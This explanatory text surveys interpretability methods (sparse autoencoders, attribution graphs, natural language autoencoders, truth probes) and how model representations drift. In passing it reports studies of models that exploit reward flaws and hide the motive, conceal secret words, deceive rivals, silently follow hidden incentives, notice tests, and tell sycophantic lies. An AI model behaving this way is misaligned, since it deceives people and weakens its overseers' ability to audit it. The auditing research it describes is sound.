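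## Can researchers read a model's reasons from its internals?

A hospital can test whether a colleague's note changes a model's diagnosis by submitting the same record with and without it, but the test doesn't show how the note changes the diagnosis. To find that out, researchers have to examine what the model computes between input and output. The Jacobian lens gives them single words. Sparse autoencoders go further by splitting an activation into parts that people can try to name. Attribution graphs trace which of those parts led to an output, and natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences.

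### Splitting an activation into features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Copying would be trivial, so engineers restrict the code that the network uses in between. A *sparse* autoencoder can have a very long code, but training penalizes it for using more than a few entries at once. When researchers apply one to a language model, it approximates each activation as

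**h** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₙ**d**ₙ,

where each **d** is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each z is an amount. Nearly all the amounts are zero. The autoencoder learns one dictionary of features for all activations and works out new amounts for each. In a common version, training reduces

|**h** − rebuilt **h**|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

and a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features.

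In the two-unit layer described earlier, a patient with a worried doctor and a diabetic parent produces the activation (0.5, 0.87). Anyone with the dictionary can see that this is the sum of "worried doctor", (1, 0), and "diabetic parent", (−0.5, 0.87).

Training does not name the features or make them meaningful. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the texts in which a feature is most active, writes a label, and checks how well the label predicts where the feature is active in other texts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can pass this check even if it describes something that only accompanies what the feature responds to. In the hospital program, a feature that responds to a high number of blood tests could be labelled "worried doctor", and the label could predict the feature's activity well until the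 hospital began testing everyone.

The method also relies on assumptions about how models store information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features combine by addition and that few are active at a time. If a model stores some information differently, the dictionary may miss it.

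### Tracing features to an output

Some features in an activation may have no effect on the answer, so a list of the activation's features is not enough to identify the operative reason. An attribution graph adds estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Anthropic used attribution graphs to find the two routes by which Claude added 36 and 59.

Šekrst and Geld discuss another case, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". The graph was only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas feature and putting one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is evidence that the Texas feature had played a part in the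 original answer.

However, the graph directly describes a replacement model, which the researchers trained to imitate the original using more readable parts. Two models can give the same outputs by different steps, so even a good imitation may misdescribe the original. The intervention reduces this worry because the original model itself answered "Sacramento", but doesn't remove it entirely, since the features the researchers changed came from the replacement. Each graph also takes a lot of human work and covers only one prompt.

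### Putting an activation into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with English. Their autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model they want to study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation **h** in the place where the model would normally take in a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only this text, z, and produces an activation R(z). Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error

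L = average of |**h** − R(z)|².

The researchers report how well this works as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of |**h** − **m**|²),

where **m** is the average activation. A system that always guesses **m** scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing **m** gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, it explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

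Unmodified copies of the model are bad at both jobs, so the researchers gave them initial training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

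In the main stage, the verbalizer has no summaries to copy and gets a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from its text. The reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's latest text. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. For three Claude models, the finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

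A rhyming couplet provided one test of the explanations. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had settled on the rhyme in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this explanation by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference **Δ** between the two results, and changed the model's activation at the line break to

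**h** + α|**h**| **Δ**/|**Δ**|,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common as the new rhyme. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. The researchers therefore tried an edit whose words would not appear in the answer. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the instructions above the conversation contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and altered the activation to match, odd numbers became more common, and the increase was larger than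 after a random change to the activation. The setup is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

The explanations have also led to discoveries that people could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers then suspected, and found, training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

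In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. The researchers recovered the word in most cases by describing in words how each model's activations differed from those of the original model.

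### False details

The same explanations also contain many false claims. One explanation of the carrot couplet wrongly described the text as including the words "Wearing my white jacket". According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims that named a person or thing and 24 per cent of claims that gave a detail.

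Four autoencoders that Anthropic released for other companies' models did worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had another model compare each claim in the explanations with the text, and between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation from one of the autoencoders they studied gave three other names. Yet the explanations were useful. A model given only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates more than 96 per cent of the time.

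These figures may overstate the problem, because a claim that the text does not support can still be true of the model. The word "rabbit" has not yet appeared at the couplet's line break, so a judge comparing the explanation with the text might well mark it as unsupported. But this defense does not apply to the singer's names or the white jacket. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across several explanations rather than rely on single claims, and try to confirm their findings by other methods.

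### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee truth

Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of a description that *identifies* an activation from the part that *characterizes* what it does. A description can identify something even if it characterizes it wrongly. For example, a stranger can find a woman in a crowded station from the description "the surgeon in the yellow hat" even if she is an accountant. The reconstructor uses an explanation in much the same way. Suppose an explanation of the hospital program reads "Many blood-sugar tests this year; the program infers that the doctor is worried." The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second half with "the program infers that the patient is rich" would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not those words were true.

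*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that tested how much an autoencoder's reconstruction depends on the truth of its text. The researchers trained two autoencoders on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for the warm start of one and was told to make every statement false in the summaries for the other. A later version of Claude then judged the verbalizers' claims.

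| Summaries used for the warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Training almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but it left nearly all of the second verbalizer's claims false and made the first verbalizer less truthful. It did remove material that carried no information. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence vanished from the explanations within the first 12 per cent of the main training stage. A false statement can help distinguish activations if it varies with them, but this sentence was the same for every activation.

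Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a fairly good reconstruction. False claims can also be informative if they are consistently false. If a verbalizer wrote "cat" whenever the text was about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to decode "cat" as "dog", and the reconstruction would be no worse.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small artificial models whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor depended on that wording much less, which suggests that the wording was a private convention between the original pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own explanations, since translating them into French or paraphrasing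 them hardly affected the reconstruction. But a false claim remains false when translated or paraphrased, so this test would not detect a code made of regular falsehoods.

For one of the released autoencoders, Dingeto also replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of them. The method misses some real dependence, so the true figure is probably higher, but most of the score seems to come from the gist of an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the tendency was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

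Squared error can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The reconstructor's average squared error is 2 for any guess of length 1. If the verbalizer correctly writes "horizontal", only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) remain. A guess of (1, 0) then has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2. The statement halves the number of possibilities but doesn't lower the error, because the average of the remaining activations is still (0, 0).

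Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. A noisy copy of (1, 0) might lie about as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0), and the reconstructor could then use the word "horizontal" to identify the original as (1, 0). Flow-NLA reduced the growth of unsupported claims during training in three models, but it still rewards text for predicting activations, whether or not the text is true.

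### Tests of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful*, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that the activation **s**ᵢ it predicts at each layer i matches the activation **x**ᵢ the model computes. If only the final outputs match, the explanation is merely *behaviourally faithful*.

For example, one way to add the whole numbers from 1 to 4 is to keep a running total: 1, 3, 6, 10. Another is to multiply 4 by 5 and halve the result. A description of the running total would be behaviourally faithful to a machine that multiplies and halves, since both methods give 10. It would not be explanatorily faithful, because the machine never computes 3 or 6.

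To make this comparison, researchers need to know what the activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. If a pattern in the hospital program represents "worried doctor", it must carry information about whether doctors are worried, which researchers can check with a probe. The program must also use this information, so removing it should make the predictions worse. Finally, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. If researchers copy it from the program's run on a patient with a worried doctor into its run on a patient with a calm one, the program should process the second patient as if her doctor were worried.

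A reconstruction score tests neither use nor misrepresentation. The Texas and rabbit experiments come much closer, because the researchers changed an activation and observed the model's answer. Šekrst and Geld suggest making this routine for natural language autoencoders. A researcher would edit the clause that describes what an activation does. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the clause would remain unverified. If it changed, the researcher could use the difference to alter the model's activation and check whether the model then behaved as expected from the clause.

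Even a successful intervention may not show which of two descriptions of the same activation is correct. Natural language autoencoders suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote test questions to sound more realistic, and shifted the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. The model's measured suspicion that it was being tested generally changed as expected.

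Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but it might represent an artificial style or a familiar format rather than a belief about being tested. To tell which, researchers would need prompts whose style or format doesn't match their purpose, such as a real request that a user has formatted like an exam question.

### Several explanations for one model

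An explanation can pass every test that researchers set and still have an incompatible rival that also passes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, had learned to report whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, was on. There is more than one way to work this out:

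| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could compute "at least one" and "both", then answer yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could compute "only A" and "only B", and answer yes if either is true. Both methods give the same outputs, so the researchers had to examine the network's internals to tell which one it used.

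The researchers first searched for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found many, and each one they examined had several valid interpretations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the steps of each. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. The tests therefore couldn't single out one algorithm or one location for it, and statisticians would call the explanation *non-identifiable*.

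Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that dictionaries trained from different random starting values learn partly different features. In the two-unit layer, for example, one dictionary might build (0.5, 0.87) from "worried doctor" and "diabetic parent", while another might have a single feature for patients with both. Both dictionaries would rebuild the activation exactly, but a researcher who had only the second might conclude that the program treats the combination as its own category.

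Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a model nevertheless has one true explanation, in terms of the structures it has learned. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if theories far from the truth kept making successful new predictions. In their version, an explanation is probably close to the true one if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the activations respond to interventions as it implies.

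The network studied by Méloux and colleagues is a hard case for this argument, but an unusual one, because it has only four possible inputs and so offers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A language model can receive endlessly many inputs, which should make a wrong explanation easier to catch. But a large network also has vastly more places where a wrong explanation might happen to fit, and nobody can search them all. Researchers could rule out more rival explanations by requiring a closer match at every layer. At the limit, though, the only explanation left would be a list of every sum the network performs, which the hospital's engineers already have and cannot understand.

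Another reply is that people rarely need a unique explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". The right precision depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues likewise consider requiring only that an explanation let people predict or control a model's behavior.

Suppose two teams agree that the hospital's program counts blood-sugar tests, but one concludes that it treats the count as a sign of a worried doctor and the other as a sign of frequent visits. An administrator who plans to test everyone six times a year does not need to know which team is right, because both explanations imply that the program will stop working. If she instead plans to encourage more visits without tests, the difference matters, and the hospital will need an experiment to settle it.

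A partial explanation is less useful for ruling something out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the system favoured this. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder, but no access to the training data, discovered the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the autoencoder, the rate was below 3 per cent.

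That is an improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive at least 85 per cent of the time, even though it was certainly there. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. The method can also miss reasons that a model states openly. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the researchers read its activations at 50 random points in each response, though some responses ran to thousands of tokens. Claude stated in writing that it suspected a test more often than the researchers detected that suspicion in its activations.

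## What happens to an explanation when a model's internal categories change?

To read a model's internals, researchers first have to match directions in its activations to meanings. A correct match may become wrong after the model is trained further, or after a long conversation changes how it processes the same words.

### Four ways a category can change

In the two-unit layer of the hospital's program, the direction for "worried doctor" was (1, 0), so a probe for it only had to read the first unit. Suppose the engineers retrain the program on newer records.

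The category may keep its meaning while its direction in the model's activations changes. If the direction for "worried doctor" is now (0, 1), a patient with only that feature produces the activation (0, 1), and the old probe reads 0. The explanation "the program flags patients whose doctors are worried" is still true, and the engineers can fit a new probe.

The direction may instead stay the same while its meaning changes. Suppose (1, 0) now represents patients of a clinic that tests everyone. The old probe still gives clean readings of 0 and 1, so there is no obvious reason to doubt it, but any explanation that uses the probe's label is false. An engineer who shifts an activation along (1, 0) to remove the influence of worried doctors will remove the influence of being that clinic's patient instead.

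A category may also widen or narrow. If the direction starts responding to worried patients as well as worried doctors, the old label becomes wrong for some patients. If it starts responding only to worried specialists, it no longer detects a family doctor's concern. After either change, an explanation can still be correct for the cases that people happened to check.

Finally, the program may develop a new category, perhaps for patients who take a new drug. Any existing list of its reasons is then incomplete, and the gap may not show up with the old tools. If the new category points along (0.5, 0.87), the old dictionary of features will represent it as a combination of "worried doctor" and "diabetic parent". That combination matches the activation exactly, even though the patient may have neither a worried doctor nor a diabetic parent.

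### During training

All four changes can happen while a network trains. To follow them, researchers have to match features across training stages. This is difficult with separately trained sparse autoencoders, because their features may not correspond.

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to several saved copies of a model, called checkpoints. It takes the activations that all the checkpoints produce for the same text, works out a single list of amounts f, and rebuilds the activation **x** at each checkpoint c with that checkpoint's own directions:

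**x**(c) ≈ f₁**d**₁(c) + f₂**d**₂(c) + … + fₙ**d**ₙ(c).

If a feature's vector points along (1, 0) at an early checkpoint and (0, 1) at a late one, the category has moved. A vector that grows from almost no length to a long one means the category is new.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied the method to Pythia-1B, a small open model with many saved checkpoints, to study how it learns to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, its accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to more than 90 per cent.

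To find out which features mattered, the researchers estimated how far the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set each feature to zero. They then divided a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all three. If the effects were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, the shares would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Some of the real shares were:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
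|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and fragments tended to lose importance, while features for grammatical classes gained it. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off, so an explanation written after 4 billion tokens of training would have gone out of date with little change in test scores to show it.

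The method could not have shown the category "woman" widening into "people", because a feature has the same amount f at every checkpoint and so responds to the same texts throughout. Gradual widening would have appeared in the crosscoder as a narrow feature fading and a broad one growing. The people who labelled the features also had to use some judgement, and they could not interpret many of the early ones.

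BLOOM, a multilingual model, showed a similar trend across languages. Early in training, it had a feature that responded to the main verb of a sentence only in English. Later, languages more often shared the features that mattered most for agreement, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those responded to punctuation or brackets.

Researchers can also mistake a change in the model's last step for a new category. A language model scores each possible next word by applying that word's list of weights to its final activation **h**. He and colleagues call these lists the readout, and training changes them along with the model's other weights.

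The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". In an invented example, the activation **h** is (1, 2), and the weights for "are" minus those for "is" equal (1, −1). The difference in score is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the model prefers "is". If further training changes the weights so that their difference is (1, 1), the same activation gives 1 + 2 = 3, and the model prefers "are" because the new weights use a distinction the activation already contained.

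Early in the training of a Pythia language model with 6.9 billion weights, a probe of the model's internal states could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was no better than guessing. Someone who dated the category from the model's answers would therefore have dated it too late. The readout, which turns the internal states into predictions, went through its main reorganization between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. In much smaller models, making the readout learn faster closed the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's sooner, and hardly affected the final quality of the predictions.

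### From one version to the next

Developers usually turn a base model, which continues any text, into an assistant through further training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a Claude model before and after that training, using the word lists that the Jacobian lens produces.

In one test, a user writes that they took either 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, and that all their pain is gone. At the word "is", while both models were still processing the user's message, the base model's list contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The assistant's list contained "safe" for the smaller dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one.

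The assistant also reacted to its own behaviour. When the researchers told it to play another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly just before it spoke, which never happened in the base model. When they told both models not to think about something while copying a sentence, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of the assistant's trials and 17 per cent of the base model's. These words may be a reaction to failing at the task, or just to the instruction.

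Someone who studied only the base model might reasonably conclude that activations over a user's message describe the message. After further training, those activations also contain the assistant's assessment of it. The comparison concerns which words appear at which point in a text, so it does not show whether the direction for "dangerous" moved or changed its meaning.

Another experiment shows more clearly that training can add a reason that influences a model's behavior. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles for the model. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reports about bugs that an agent had invented. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bugs as real, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly"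 became more prominent in its activations.

Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25. An explanation of the original model could therefore correctly omit these concepts, but the same explanation applied to the trained model would miss most of what had made it more honest. In a second test, of deceptive role-play, removing the concepts reversed only part of the improvement.

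Other studies have measured whether directions move. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B and in a version of it with emergent misalignment, meaning it had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The cosine between the two probes' directions was about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

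A large angle between two probes can be misleading in a space with thousands of dimensions, because activations hardly vary along most of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary cosine between two probes accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that gave more weight to the directions in which activations vary accounted for 98 per cent. Sturgeon and colleagues' original probe still worked well enough to detect the main change. In the harmful model, false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities had moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement towards the average true one.

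Ying and colleagues also tested probes on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random honest answer above a random lie, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 in a base Llama model with 70 billion weights and 0.62 in the chat version. The category these probes had found seemed to narrow with further training, since it covered sycophantic lies less well. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a broader category also existed.

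### Words on a grid

Within a conversation, a model's activations depend on everything it has read so far. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a text could give familiar words a new arrangement in those activations. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words but not the grid.

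The researchers averaged the activations for each word and measured how far apart neighbours were:

E = sum of |**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ|² over all neighbouring pairs i and j.

Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" lie in a row, and their activations are single numbers. If these are 0, 3 and 1, E is 3² + 2² = 13. If they become 0, 1 and 2, E falls to 1² + 1² = 2, and the activations are in the same order as the words.

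As the list grew longer, E fell, and a plot of the activations came to resemble the grid. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at naming a valid next word. When the researchers used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as expected of two fruits, but on opposite sides in a later layer, as they were on the ring.

Days of the week were more resistant to change. Llama already arranges them in a circle from Monday to Sunday, and this circle remained the most prominent pattern after the model was given text about a ring with the days in a different order. The new ring also appeared, in weaker directions, and with enough text the model still followed it. A researcher who plotted only the strongest pattern would therefore have missed the one the task required.

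Finding a structure in a model does not show that the model can use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the rearrangement in four other models. These models continued the list well when they could do so immediately. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although the words' activations matched the grid just as closely. They also did poorly when they had to learn a rule such as "go two steps down" from examples, but most did much better when given the coordinates in writing. The models had an internal map of the grid, but it was mostly not the reason for their answers on these tasks.

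### When true and false change places

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary dialogue, mainly using the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion weights. They wrote yes-or-no questions, with "yes" correct as often as "no". Some were generic questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience.

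The researchers gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe on most of the generic questions to separate factual answers from false ones, and tested it on the rest.

The first version of this probe failed when the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. Perhaps the probe had learned to recognize the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, always labelling answers by whether they were true.

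They summarized its performance by a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

M = sum of [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)] over all questions.

A positive M means that the true answers score higher overall. The three questions and scores below are invented:

| Question (true answer) | True, false scores before | Difference | True, false scores after | Difference |
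|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can chakras heal a broken bone? (No) | 2.0, −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.0, 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Do chakras emit measurable energy? (No) | 1.2, −0.8 | 2.0 | −0.4, 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Are chakras part of a spiritual tradition? (Yes) | 0.5, −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Margin | | 7.0 | | −3.0 |

The margin changes sign although the third question does not flip, so a negative total does not mean that the probe misjudges every answer.

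The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for questions on the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

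| Correct answers to questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakra case is the clearer of the two, because people can dispute which answers about a model's consciousness are factual.

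The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in a model with 12 billion weights, and a model with 4 billion showed little change. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had almost no effect on the margin, and one about a language model that becomes conscious had only a modest effect. When the chakra conversation was extended with an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the margin moved much of the way back.

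### Did the category change?

The model may have kept its category "factual" and put different claims in it, just as someone who becomes convinced that a poisonous mushroom is edible changes her mind about the mushroom, not about what "edible" means. Another interpretation is that "factual" came to mean something else inside the model, but the generic questions count against this. If the direction had simply reversed its meaning, "sound cannot travel through a vacuum" should have switched classification along with the claims about chakras.

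A separate experiment gives some evidence of a change in meaning. The researchers found a direction that predicted, just before Gemma answered, whether the answer would be yes. Pushing activations along this direction made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. However, this was not the factuality direction, and its effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation. The researchers did not establish whether the factuality direction influences answers.

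Lampinen and colleagues favour a second interpretation, in which the model takes on a role and its activations reflect what fits that role. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, in which one claims to be conscious and the other denies it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma processed each side in turn, which is hard to see as a lasting change in what the model treats as true. This interpretation also fits the weak effect of the stories, since a model telling a story is not asserting the story's claims itself.

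However, playing a role does not always have this effect. Sturgeon and colleagues had models role-play historical figures such as Darwin, who accepted some theories that scientists have since rejected. The models' responses were convincingly in character, but their activations for the outdated claims barely moved towards the true side. Even after training on 300 examples of a character's speech, Llama's activations moved by only 0.05, compared with 0.28 on the same scale for emergent misalignment.

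The two studies used different models. Sturgeon and colleagues also took their readings from claims in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from the model's own answers. Where the claims appeared probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that putting them in the model's turn made no significant difference. Saying that the model was playing a role therefore still doesn't explain why some roles affect the activations and others hardly do.

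It is also possible that the probe never measured factuality. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a game in which a model is given a secret number, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the correct number and a rival the other one. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either.

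Jayabahu tested such a probe on a Gemma model that had learned to deceive every rival. In conversations with rivals, the probe almost never ranked the true number above the false one, scoring 0.006 where guessing would score 0.5. This low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, because the same probe scores 0.994 (1 − 0.006) as a detector of the *required* answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true number perfectly. The prompt stated the number, so this second probe may only have found a stored copy, but the example still shows that a reversed probe does not prove that a category has changed.

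Lampinen's opposite-day examples are a precaution of this sort because they separate the true answer from the required one, but they cannot separate truth from everything else that usually accompanies it. On opposite day, the speaker still knows that sound cannot travel through a vacuum and is only playing a game. A probe that tracked what the speaker sincerely believes would therefore pass the opposite-day test, then reverse when the speaker became a believer in chakras. The role interpretation and the doubt about the probe may thus describe the same thing, a probe that measured a speaker's apparent convictions all along.

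*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) raises a similar doubt. A probe was trained on a small Qwen model's first answers and then left unchanged. Its score later rose both when the model corrected a mistake and when it repeated one, so the probe seemed to track whichever answer the model was settling on. The pattern did not hold in four other models.

Training a fresh probe for each new setting would not show whether the model's categories had changed, because the probe may change when the categories do not. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 differently worded instructions for the secret-number game. For one of them, a fresh probe and an older probe trained under other instructions both scored perfectly with allies. With rivals, the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the older one scored 0.986 on the same activations.

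Whichever interpretation is right, someone using an unchanged probe to catch false statements would have missed the false claims about chakras, because the probe would have classified them as factual just when the model started making them.

### Drift in animal brains

Neuroscientists have found that the set of neurons involved in a familiar task can change while the animal goes on performing it, a phenomenon they call *representational drift*. In 2017, Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues reported on mice that ran through a virtual maze and turned left or right according to a visual cue. The researchers followed the same neurons in the parietal cortex for weeks. The mice continued to do the task well, but many neurons that had been active at one stage of it fell silent or became active at another.

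Drift also makes probes inaccurate. In 2021, Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues recorded neurons in the part of the mouse brain that processes smells, and trained a classifier on the first day's activity to identify odours. When tested on activity from about a month later, the classifier did little better than guessing.

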